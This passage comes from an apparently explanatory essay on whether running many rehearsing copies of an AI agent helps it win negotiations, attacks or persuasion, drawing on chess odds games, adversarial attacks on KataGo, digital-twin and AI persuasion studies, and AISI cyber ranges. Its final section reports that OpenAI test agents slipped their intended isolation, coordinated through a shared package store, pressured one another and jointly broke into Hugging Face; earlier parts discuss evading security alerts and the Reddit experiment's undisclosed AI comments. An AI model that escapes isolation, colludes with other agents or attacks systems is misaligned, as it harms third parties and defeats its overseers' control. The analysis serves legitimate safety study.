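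People also learn from playing. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over a series of fast games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Jeffery Xiong then won 20–14, despite a losing record on his first day. He said his many earlier games against a version of Leela without a queen had helped him. Benjamin had used more general knowledge, winning his first two games by steering towards blocked positions, which chess programs have long handled badly.

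These matches were mostly informal, often with small stakes, but they are good evidence that a program can overcome a substantial disadvantage against excellent players who have little time. They don't show that search during the game was the main reason for the program's success. In the queen-for-knight games, Leela averaged only one to two seconds a move. According to VnExpress, it had played more than 2.5 billion training games against itself by June 2024, so most of its preparation came before it played any of these opponents.

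### The Go programs that lost to weak players

Search and practice can produce a program that plays far above human level but still loses to an opponent trained against it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won 97% of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, which is already enough to beat any human.

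The opponent is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before it loses the stones.

More search helped only partly, because it relied on the same mistaken evaluations of positions. KataGo still lost 82% of the games with a million visits per move, and 72% with ten million, at which point a move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

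One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

This is also an experiment in rehearsal, because the attacking program could query KataGo's own network without limit. It practised against an exact copy of its opponent and then beat the original. It won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Both had the same weakness, but the attack had adapted to the details of KataGo's play. The human expert, who understood the idea behind the trap, also beat Leela Zero. Understanding why a plan works may therefore prepare an agent better than practising many times against an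 approximate copy.

KataGo's developer began to include examples of the trap in training, which stopped the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others. In each case they trained a new attack against the improved program. With 65,536 visits per move for the defender, the attacks achieved:

| Defence | Games won by the attack |
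|---|---|
| Adding examples of the trap to KataGo's training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of finding an attack and training against it | 42% |
| Replacing the type of neural network | 78% |

All three attacks used variations of the same ring. Humans find the variations equally easy to answer, but the programs didn't learn a general rule that covered them. Search was more effective against some attacks than others. One attack on the program with nine rounds of training won 81% of games when the defender made 512 visits per move, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

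Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises against copies of itself meets only opponents that judge positions as it does, so none of them exploit its mistakes. The haulage company's agent would have the same problem if another copy of the same model played the owner. Both might think that a guarantee for the drivers' jobs settled the matter, and the objection that the guarantee is unenforceable would never come up in rehearsal.

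More varied practice might help. Wang and colleagues suggest training against a population of agents, or using the kind of method that succeeded in poker, although that method is difficult to apply to larger games. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which gives defenders an advantage, but only once they know the attack.

### From the board to a negotiation

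The possible moves in a negotiation can't all be listed. The owner of the haulage firm can put her daughter on the call, ask for a week to think, or mention a lawsuit that appears in none of the documents. A chess program can search ten moves ahead and still know exactly where every piece would stand, but a simulation that predicts each of the owner's replies correctly 80% of the time gets five in a row right only 33% of the time.

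Unlike a chess opponent, the owner may also want a sale as much as the company does, so preparing for her most damaging reply would lead the agent to give away too much. The agent needs to know how likely each reply is. Suppose an opening offer of £1.6 million has a 50% chance of leading to a deal if she stays on the call, and the simulated owner hangs up 10% of the time. The offer then appears to have a 45% chance of success, so the agent chooses it over an opening offer of £1.8 million, which has a 38% chance. If the real owner would hang up half the time, the lower offer's true chance is 25%, and the agent has chosen the worse opening. More search in the same simulation would only make the agent more confident in that choice.

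Results from games are also averages over many attempts, whereas the company has only one call. Playing without a rook, Leela won 39 of its 59 fast games against top grandmasters and failed to win the other 20.

Someone who expects a large advantage from forking could reply that open situations favor the cleverer side. The rules of chess protect the human player by limiting what a program can do, but an agent in a negotiation can invent a new form of payment or find a buyer for the unwanted lorries. People may also have blind spots as bad as KataGo's. This argument is reasonable, and the game results don't show whether it is right. Tseng and colleagues draw a different lesson, about the agent's own weaknesses. If programs far above human level can't be made secure on a board with fixed rules, they expect agents to be even harder to secure in open-ended tasks.

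The Go attack depended on access to the opponent, and in a negotiation the human side may have more of that access. If the company's agent uses a commercial model, the owner's adviser can rent the same model and practise against it before the call, while the company can't run a copy of the owner.

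## Rehearsing on simulated people

The program that beat KataGo practised against an exact copy of its opponent, but the haulage company can only rehearse with an imitation of the owner. The fourth premise is that practice with an imitation transfers to the real person.

Transfer is the degree to which success in simulation predicts success in reality. Its measure is the correlation, across a set of plans, between the share of rehearsals in which the simulated owner accepts a plan and the chance that the real owner would accept it. If the correlation is 1, the company can rank its plans as well in simulation as in reality, while if it is 0, rehearsal doesn't help the company choose between them.

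A simulated owner can be much too agreeable and still be useful. If she accepts every plan 40 percentage points too often, the best plan still ranks first, though the company overestimates its chance of being accepted. Another simulated owner might accept 30% of offers, as the real one would, but prefer quick payment when the real one prefers guarantees for her drivers. The company would then estimate its chances realistically but choose a poor plan.

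The company would notice fairly soon that the simulated people are too agreeable, since ten real calls can be enough to show that the estimates are far too high. A wrong ranking is much harder to detect. Suppose the correlation between rehearsal scores and true chances is 0.5, and the true chances have a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, as in the earlier example. The correlation between the scores and the actual yes-or-no answers is then only about 0.08, because each result is mostly luck. Even if the company used good and bad plans alike, it would need around 570 real calls to distinguish that correlation from zero.

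### From a folder of documents to a rehearsed call

The company first builds a model of the owner by giving a language model her firm's accounts, her public statements and perhaps notes from people who have met her, and instructing it to reply as she would. These documents may leave out what matters most. They might show that she took no salary last year, but not whether she did so out of generosity or desperation. The language model will fill such gaps with whatever is typical of people like her, which may not be true of her.

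Next, copies of the agent try their plans in conversation with this model. Each simulated reply depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake affects the rest of the call. The same plan can also, by chance, succeed in one rehearsal and fail in the next.

The company then has to score the results. It can easily count how often the simulated owner says yes, but this may not predict the real owner's answer, because she would have to face her drivers and explain the sale to her family, while the language model has no such consequences to consider. If the company scores softer signs instead, such as how friendly the simulated owner sounds, it may choose the most charming plan rather than the one most likely to lead to a sale.

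Finally, one copy joins the real call with the highest-scoring plan. Choosing plans by score favors those that exploit mistakes in the simulation, as it does with any noisy judge. The agent also remembers its rehearsals, which were with a simulated owner. If she always relaxed when the agent mentioned her retirement, the agent may keep bringing it up even after the real owner changes the subject.

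More rehearsals help with only some of this. Suppose the simulation misjudges each plan's chance by an amount with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, and makes the same mistake each time the agent rehearses that plan. The company can afford 1,000 rehearsals. Dividing them in different ways gives roughly these results:

| Plans | Rehearsals of each plan | Real chance of a deal with the chosen plan |
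|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 32% |
| 100 | 10 | 37% |
| 10 | 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | Unlimited | 42% |

With one rehearsal each, about 300 of the 1,000 plans get a yes, and the company can't tell which of them were lucky. Rehearsing each plan repeatedly removes the luck but not the simulation's mistakes, so even unlimited rehearsals do no better than the noisy judge in the earlier example. Any further gain depends on how well a language model can imitate a person.

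### Predicting a group and predicting one person

Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a language model that imitates a particular person using detailed information about them. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that these twins reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Relative accuracy adjusts for how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people give the same answer 80% of the time when they retake a survey, and their twins match them 68% of the time, relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

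A second project, Twin-2K-500, built its twins from over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins had a relative accuracy of 88% on questions that weren't used to build them, but they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the people themselves. Both projects tested their twins mainly on well-known surveys and experiments, and the underlying models' training data may have included descriptions of some of these.

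Peng and colleagues therefore went back to the people in Twin-2K-500 with 19 new studies, covering subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. The people and their twins answered the same questions, which produced 164 outcomes to compare. To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, and subtracted the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, answering 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. They also measured, for each question, how strongly the twins' answers correlated with the people's:

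| Source of the answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full twin, given over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629, so an accuracy of 0.748 is a modest improvement. Most of that improvement comes from the language model's general knowledge of people. The full twins were not clearly more accurate than models given only basic facts such as age, sex, income and party. Their correlation was higher, but at 0.197 it is still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

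Park's team reported much higher correlations, but calculated them across all the questions for each person. If people rated holidays, tax forms and toothache from 1 to 7, a model that answered 7, 3 and 1 for everybody would match most individuals' ratings closely without any information about them. Peng's team calculated correlations across people for each question, so a model could score well only by predicting how people's answers differed.

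Predicting groups is easier, but the twins weren't especially good at that either. Their average answer to a question differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. By the researchers' calculation, the twins' average is about as informative as the average of ten real people. A company testing an advertisement might find this useful, but it could survey ten customers inexpensively. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

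The study describes several distortions behind these results, including stereotyping and excessive rationality. Both could mislead the haulage company. A simulated owner who weighs every offer sensibly would accept a good price from a buyer she dislikes, while the real owner might refuse out of pride. A twin can also get individual answers right while its traits fit together differently from a person's. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests for this using personality questionnaires. If the traits do fit together differently, the company can't assume that a simulated owner who scores as agreeable will negotiate like an agreeable person.

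None of this measures transfer across plans, which the company needs. The company is choosing among many plans for one owner, so it needs to know how she differs from other owners only where that changes which plan is best. A plan's chance of working with her depends partly on how well it works on owners in general and partly on how well it suits her in particular. A model of a typical owner could be enough to estimate the general part.

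How much this helps the company depends on how much owners differ. If the general part accounts for half the variance between plans, a simulation that captured only that part, but captured it perfectly, would have a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, with the plans' true chances of success. The top-scoring plan of 1,000 would then succeed about 48% of the time. If the general part accounts for only a tenth of the variance, the correlation is 0.32 and the top-scoring plan succeeds about 38% of the time. A good generic simulation would get most of the available gain in the first case, but in the second the company would need a much better twin than anyone has yet shown.

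### Sixteen drafts for each Reddit post

Several experiments have tested AI persuasion on real people, and some had a model choose among candidate messages. The most realistic took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community with almost four million users. People post an opinion there for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that a University of Zurich team secretly posted AI-written comments there between November 2024 and March 2025.

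For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies. Another model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the winner went online after a delay of around 15 minutes. One group of posts received replies based only on the text of the post. For a second group, a model also guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. For a third, the drafts came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports these results:

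| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, with personal details | 18.0% |
| AI, from the post alone | 16.8% |
| AI, trained on past successes | 9.0% |
| Human users | 2.7% |

The team describes this as three to six times the human rate. Many ordinary comments on Reddit take little effort, so the human rate is easy to beat. But the personalised comments also did better than 98% of the community's most successful regular users. The team commented on 1,061 posts and excluded those that users later deleted, which left 478.

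These figures can't show how much the tournament helped, because every AI comment had won one. If the models had posted the first of their 16 drafts each time, they might have earned 16% or 8%. A knockout between 16 drafts has four rounds. If the judge picks the better draft 70% of the time in every match, the best draft wins the tournament 24% of the time, compared with 6% if the judge guesses. How much this helps depends on how much better the best draft is than the others. The choice of model to write the drafts clearly made a difference, since the model trained on past successes did about half as well as the others, even though its drafts went through the same kind of tournament.

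The experiment is better known for the dispute over its ethics. The university's ethics committee had approved it, a researcher checked each comment before it went online, and the team planned to tell the community afterwards. The team wanted to avoid a weakness of earlier studies, whose paid participants knew researchers were watching them. But the people on Reddit hadn't agreed to take part, and the community's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. On some accounts, the AI had also posed as someone with relevant personal experience, such as a trauma counsellor. When the team revealed the experiment in 2025, the moderators complained to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher. The team decided not to publish the full study, so no journal has reviewed these results.

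### What selection adds to a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that includes the missing comparison. Language models discussed political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between people the AI had tried to persuade and a control group.

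In some conversations, the model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn, and a judge chose which one the participant saw. The judge was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind and what the person would say next. In this report's terms, the system forked the agent at every turn and committed one branch, but it didn't rehearse because it didn't simulate the rest of the conversation.

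Hackenburg and colleagues give the results for each model, in percentage points of persuasion:

| Model | Replies per turn | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
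| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.8 | 12.7 |

According to the study's summary, extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. That figure matches the first row, so the largest gain attributed to training came from choosing among 12 replies. Training Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations added almost nothing by itself, while selection added 2.3 points for the two Llama models together. With selection, the smallest model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

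Selection helped the commercial models far less, adding 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the judge less to choose from. Current models are newer than any in the table, so it doesn't show how much selection would help them. But if better models also write more consistent replies, selection will help less as models improve.

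If quality and errors are normally distributed, generating 1,000 replies per turn would give about twice the gain of 12 replies and 1.7 times the gain of 20. That would be roughly 4.6 points for the Llama models, and 1.4 points instead of 0.8 for the commercial models in the later test. Rare errors in the judge could reduce or reverse the gain.

Varying the candidates might help more than adding more of them. All the candidates at a given turn came from a model following the same persuasion strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing between strategies would have worked better. Compared with simply telling a model to be persuasive, telling it to rely on facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive, while telling it to listen first and draw out the person's views made it 1.5 points less persuasive. The researchers learned this by trying the strategies on thousands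 of real people, and the haulage company has no such evidence.

### Personal details and false claims

The same experiments suggest that knowing the listener helps only a little. Some of the models received details such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for holding their current view. This added 0.4 percentage points on average, and never more than one point. In the Reddit experiment, the AI comments based on personal details earned deltas only 1.2 percentage points more often than those based on the post alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

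An earlier debate experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* seems to point the other way. GPT-4 received demographic information about its opponents and was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where one side did better. But its opponents were human, so the figure combines the benefit of the information with whatever skill GPT-4 had without it.

The effects may be small because the same arguments work on most people, in which case a generic simulation would be good enough, or because the models didn't know how to use what they had learned. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. Findings about political opinions may also be a poor guide to selling a company, since the same statistic on hospital waiting times can convince two different voters, but an owner who wants to retire needs a different offer from one who wants to protect her drivers.

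Among the Llama models, selection also increased the number of claims in the replies and lowered the share that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. Selection did not clearly reduce the commercial models' accuracy. Accuracy fell more with other changes that made models persuasive. For example, when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

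The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes more claims also makes more mistakes. For the haulage company a mistake could still be expensive, because the owner's lawyer will check what the agent said about the payment terms.

### Beating experts without choosing between drafts

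In June 2026, a team from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial models with several groups of people over 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants. The methods include no rehearsal step in which a model wrote several replies and a judge picked one. Each model followed a fixed instruction to persuade by giving information, the strategy that had done best in 2025, and replied in under a second.

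The three groups in the first study moved participants' opinions by these amounts:

| Persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. In a later study, the AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

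Only the human persuaders were selected by contest. Before the first study, 1,154 people competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations, and the researchers invited roughly the best tenth to continue. The contest used real conversations, so the selection didn't depend on the accuracy of a simulation. The winners later did 2.5 points better than ordinary people, but they also had better pay and about three hours of practice, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

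Practice did surprisingly little to make the debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the participant's mind, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

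The AI seems to have outperformed the debaters because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. A voice call imposes a similar limit. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say, and the owner would probably interrupt.

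The slowed-down AI spent most of its time waiting, about a minute and a half before each reply. An agent could use a pause like that to draft and compare a hundred replies. Nobody has tested whether this would restore the AI's lead. It lost four points by slowing down, and the 2025 results suggest that a strong model would gain around one from comparing drafts.

The effects also faded among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Selling a company usually takes months after the first agreement, so the owner would have time to change her mind. She would also have more at stake than a survey answer or a £1 bonus.

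These experiments leave the fourth premise largely untested. They show that an AI can persuade people well without rehearsal, and that a judge trained on tens of thousands of real conversations can slightly improve the AI's replies. In a direct test, agents would rehearse against simulations of particular people and then use their winning plans on the real people. Their results would be compared with those of agents that used the same amount of computation to prepare in other ways. Cicero's games against real Diplomacy players came closest to this.

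### How far ahead a simulation can see

Even an excellent model of a person may only be accurate for a short time. In his essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger argues from chaos theory that some predictions have a limit that greater intelligence can't remove. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so any error in the starting information eventually ruins the forecast. If the error doubles every D minutes, the forecast remains useful for:

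time = D × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

Suppose, for illustration, that errors in a simulated conversation double every two minutes, though nobody has measured the actual rate. The starting error would grow about 33,000-fold over a half-hour call. If the company knew the owner's state of mind a thousand times more precisely, the forecast would stay accurate only 20 minutes longer. Running more copies wouldn't extend the forecast, because they all start from the same incomplete knowledge of her.

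The problem is worse for whole societies, where people respond to one another and to predictions about what they will do. Over the three years that Patel's imaginary chief executive simulates, a resignation or a change of government could matter more than anything in the plan.

A supporter of forking can accept these limits and reply that a planner can benefit from slightly better odds without knowing the future, as a casino does. If rehearsal raised the company's chance of a deal from 30% to 37%, it would gain about seven extra deals in every hundred calls. Its opponents face the same limits, so a planner who can predict five minutes ahead may still beat one who can predict only two. This argument works well for a firm that buys many companies, but in a single call a seven-point edge will usually make no difference to the outcome.

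Another reply is that the company can look for a plan that works in many possible futures. Weather forecasters do something similar when they run a model many times from slightly different starting points to see how far the results spread. The company could rehearse with a variety of simulated owners, instead of one best guess. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she mainly wants to retire and a 40% chance that she mainly wants to protect her drivers' jobs, and the plans have these chances of success:

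| Plan | If she wants to retire | If she wants to protect jobs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick sale | 55% | 5% | 35% |
| Job guarantees | 5% | 55% | 25% |
| Some of both | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A company that rehearses only with the more likely owner will choose the quick sale, but if it rehearses with both, it will choose the mixed offer and gain five points. The quick sale is better only if the company is more than 70% sure that the owner wants to retire.

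The safety of the mixed offer depends on which owners the company thought to simulate. If the real owner has a worry that none of them had, no rehearsal will have tested the offer against it.

The agent can also adapt during the call, so it has less need to predict how the call will go. It could prepare both specialised plans and begin by asking the owner what she wants from a sale. If she answers truthfully, its chance of success rises to 55%, a bigger improvement than it got from rehearsing with both kinds of owner. If her answer is misleading one time in five, the chance is 45%. A person selling her company has good reasons not to reveal what she wants most, especially to a buyer who seems to have prepared for every answer.

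## Real attempts against people who notice and respond

The haulage company loses only inference compute when a rehearsal fails. After a failed real attempt, the owner knows what the company wants and how it argues, and she may stop answering, hire a lawyer or warn other sellers. The fifth premise is that forking remains an advantage despite reactions like these.

### Retries and detection

A simple model shows how much such reactions matter. An agent makes one real attempt after another at the same goal. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. Each failure has a probability d of ending the campaign, because the other side notices and shuts the agent out. Otherwise the agent is back where it started. If S is the chance that it eventually succeeds, then:

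S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

The second term is the chance of failing without being shut out, multiplied by the chance of succeeding from there. Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | d = 0 | d = 0.05 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 51% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 100% | 90% | 68% | 46% | 30% |

If nobody ever notices a failure, the agent is certain to succeed eventually, and rehearsal only saves time. An agent with a 5% chance per attempt needs 20 attempts on average, and one with a 30% chance needs between three and four. If every failure ends the campaign, the agent has only one attempt, so S equals p. Rehearsal raises S the most when d is between these extremes. When d is 0.2, for example, rehearsal that raises p from 5% to 30% raises the chance of eventual success from 21% to 68%.

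The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds for the whole campaign are the odds for one attempt divided by d. With d = 0.2, being able to retry multiplies the odds by five, however good the agent is. Raising p from 5% to 30% multiplies them by about eight, so the two together multiply them by about 40.

Extra copies add little to a campaign like this if they have to take turns. With p at 5% and d at 0.2, the campaign lasts about four attempts on average and has about a 0.5% chance of reaching a twentieth. An operator with a thousand copies would do better to use most of them for rehearsal.

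The company also has to judge its plans differently when it can retry. Suppose a low opening offer has a 30% chance of success, but it offends the owner and 30% of refusals are final. A gentler approach has a 20% chance of success, and only 10% of refusals are final. If the company has one call, it should make the low offer. If it can keep calling until the owner refuses for good, the gentler approach succeeds 71% of the time and the low offer 59%. A judge that scores plans only on their chance of immediate success would choose the low offer in both cases.

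### When the opponent learns

In the model, p stays the same from one attempt to the next. But p varied greatly between tasks in the earlier results on repeated attempts, and it could also vary greatly between opponents. If a 5% success rate means that one owner in twenty would accept any reasonable offer and the rest would never sell, calling the same owner again doesn't help.

Opponents can also learn from a failed attempt without ending the campaign. An owner who has heard one argument about retirement will have an answer ready for the next. If each failure halves the agent's chance on the following attempt, an agent that starts at 30% has only a 49% chance of ever succeeding, even if nobody ever shuts it out. One that starts at 5% has about a 10% chance. Almost all of these successes come in the first few attempts, so further copies add little.

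But the agent learns too, and real attempts are a better source of information than its simulation. Suppose its first attempt has a 5% chance of success, d is 0.2, and it learns enough from each failure to add five percentage points to its next chance. Its chance of eventual success is then about 45%, compared with 21% without learning. If the operator passes each lesson to all the copies, every later attempt benefits.

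Another assumption in the model is that the other side reacts at once. Suppose instead that after the other side notices a failure, the agent can make ten more attempts before it is shut out. With p at 5% and d at 0.2, the chance of eventual success rises from 21% to 53%. With a hundred more attempts, success is almost certain. Many copies acting at once can therefore be very useful against an opponent who reacts slowly, though they add little against one who reacts after each attempt.

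### Many tries or only one

An agent can sometimes fail many times without consequences, for example when it has many separate targets. If the company would buy any haulage firm and has a 5% chance of a deal with each owner, it has a 99.4% chance of at least one deal among a hundred owners. But if the owners talk to one another, and each refusal has a 20% chance of turning all the rest against the company, its chance falls to 21%, no better than with a single owner who remembers earlier attempts.

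Another is software that the agent can run for itself. Anyone with a copy of a program can test it on their own computer without its makers finding out about the failures. The researchers who attacked KataGo, for example, practised against a copy of the program itself. But a copy doesn't include the people who watch over the program in use, or the way a particular organisation has set it up. Practice on a copy can raise p for the real attempt, but the agent learns little about d from it.

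A negotiation usually allows only one or very few tries. The owner is on the call, so she notices every failure. If she would agree to another call after one in five of her refusals, d would be 0.8, and the company's chance of success would rise only from 30% to 35%.

Public acts are similar. Once a company announces a takeover bid, rival bidders and regulators know about it, and they still know if the company withdraws it. Patel's imaginary chief executive can simulate buying eBay as often as it likes, but its first real filing reveals its intentions to the regulator.

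An operator can sometimes turn one big attempt into several smaller ones. For example, a retailer can try a new price in one town before using it everywhere, and if the trial fails, it loses little money. But the trial is still a real attempt, so competitors may see it, and a price that worked in one town may fail elsewhere.

### Simulated networks with nobody on guard

Cyber tests provide some of the clearest measurements of p for a long task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude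 Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second cyber range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

At a success rate of 3 in 10, ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of including at least one success. But ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and at 7% the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be only about half. With so few runs, the rise from three successes to six could also be partly luck, although the newer version's completion of Cooling Tower supports AISI's view that it is stronger.

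More important, AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the AI model was not penalized for actions that would trigger a security alert. In the model above, that means d was zero. With d at 0.2, the chance of eventual success would drop from near certainty to 68%.

Defenders would probably lower p as well, because they can interrupt an attempt before it finishes. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who stopped the attack, only 19% of otherwise successful attempts would finish. A 30% success rate would fall to about 6%, and with d still at 0.2, the chance of eventual success would be about 24%. These detection rates are invented, because AISI's test didn't measure any. In July, AISI said its ranges still lacked active defenders and penalties for triggering alerts.

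More computation also improved single attempts. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It reports that performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute, with no sign of levelling off. Against a watchful defender, one longer attempt may be a better use of the compute than ten shorter ones, since each new attempt is another chance to be noticed. But a longer attempt may also include more actions that the defender could notice.

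AISI later built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted attack route. It took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

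On this range, extra copies would have made little difference, because Sol's chance of success seems to have been close to zero and the newer models hardly needed a second attempt.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but it still had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. Help Net Security lists other limits: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, turned off one security feature for technical reasons, and, through a set-up mistake, given the models a better starting position than it had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Such a team would have most of a day to notice a 15-hour attack.

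### Agents that found one another

In July 2026, a large group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the company responded. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but before the break-in some found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board.

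Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

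These agents were parallel copies of two models, mostly working on different tasks. They were not forked from one agent mid-task, but the case still shows what happens when separate copies begin to communicate.

Isolated branches each have to make every discovery for themselves. Suppose a goal requires three discoveries in order, and each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making any one of them. If 1,200 agents work in isolation, the chance that any of them makes all three is about one in a million. If they share each discovery and all work on the next one, the group has a 70% chance of making each discovery and a 34% chance of making all three. The message board worked somewhat like the snapshots in the ten-step repair, because no agent had to repeat a step that another had finished.

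One agent found working login details for Hugging Face on 10 July and posted them. The next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. Another agent confirmed that this worked, and hundreds soon left other projects to join the attack. That afternoon, a different agent ran its own commands on the servers, and others built on its access. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and that more than 90% of them joined.

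The agents also divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of their work on to others. The agents developed signals for claiming a job or telling others to stop, but they still interfered with one another, and the main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of completing their task so that the others would learn the result, a risk that would make no sense for an isolated branch. Some acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and sometimes putting considerable pressure on them. Shulman thought copies would need suitable values before they sacrificed themselves for one another. These agents risked failing a test rather than being deleted, but nobody had asked them to form a group.

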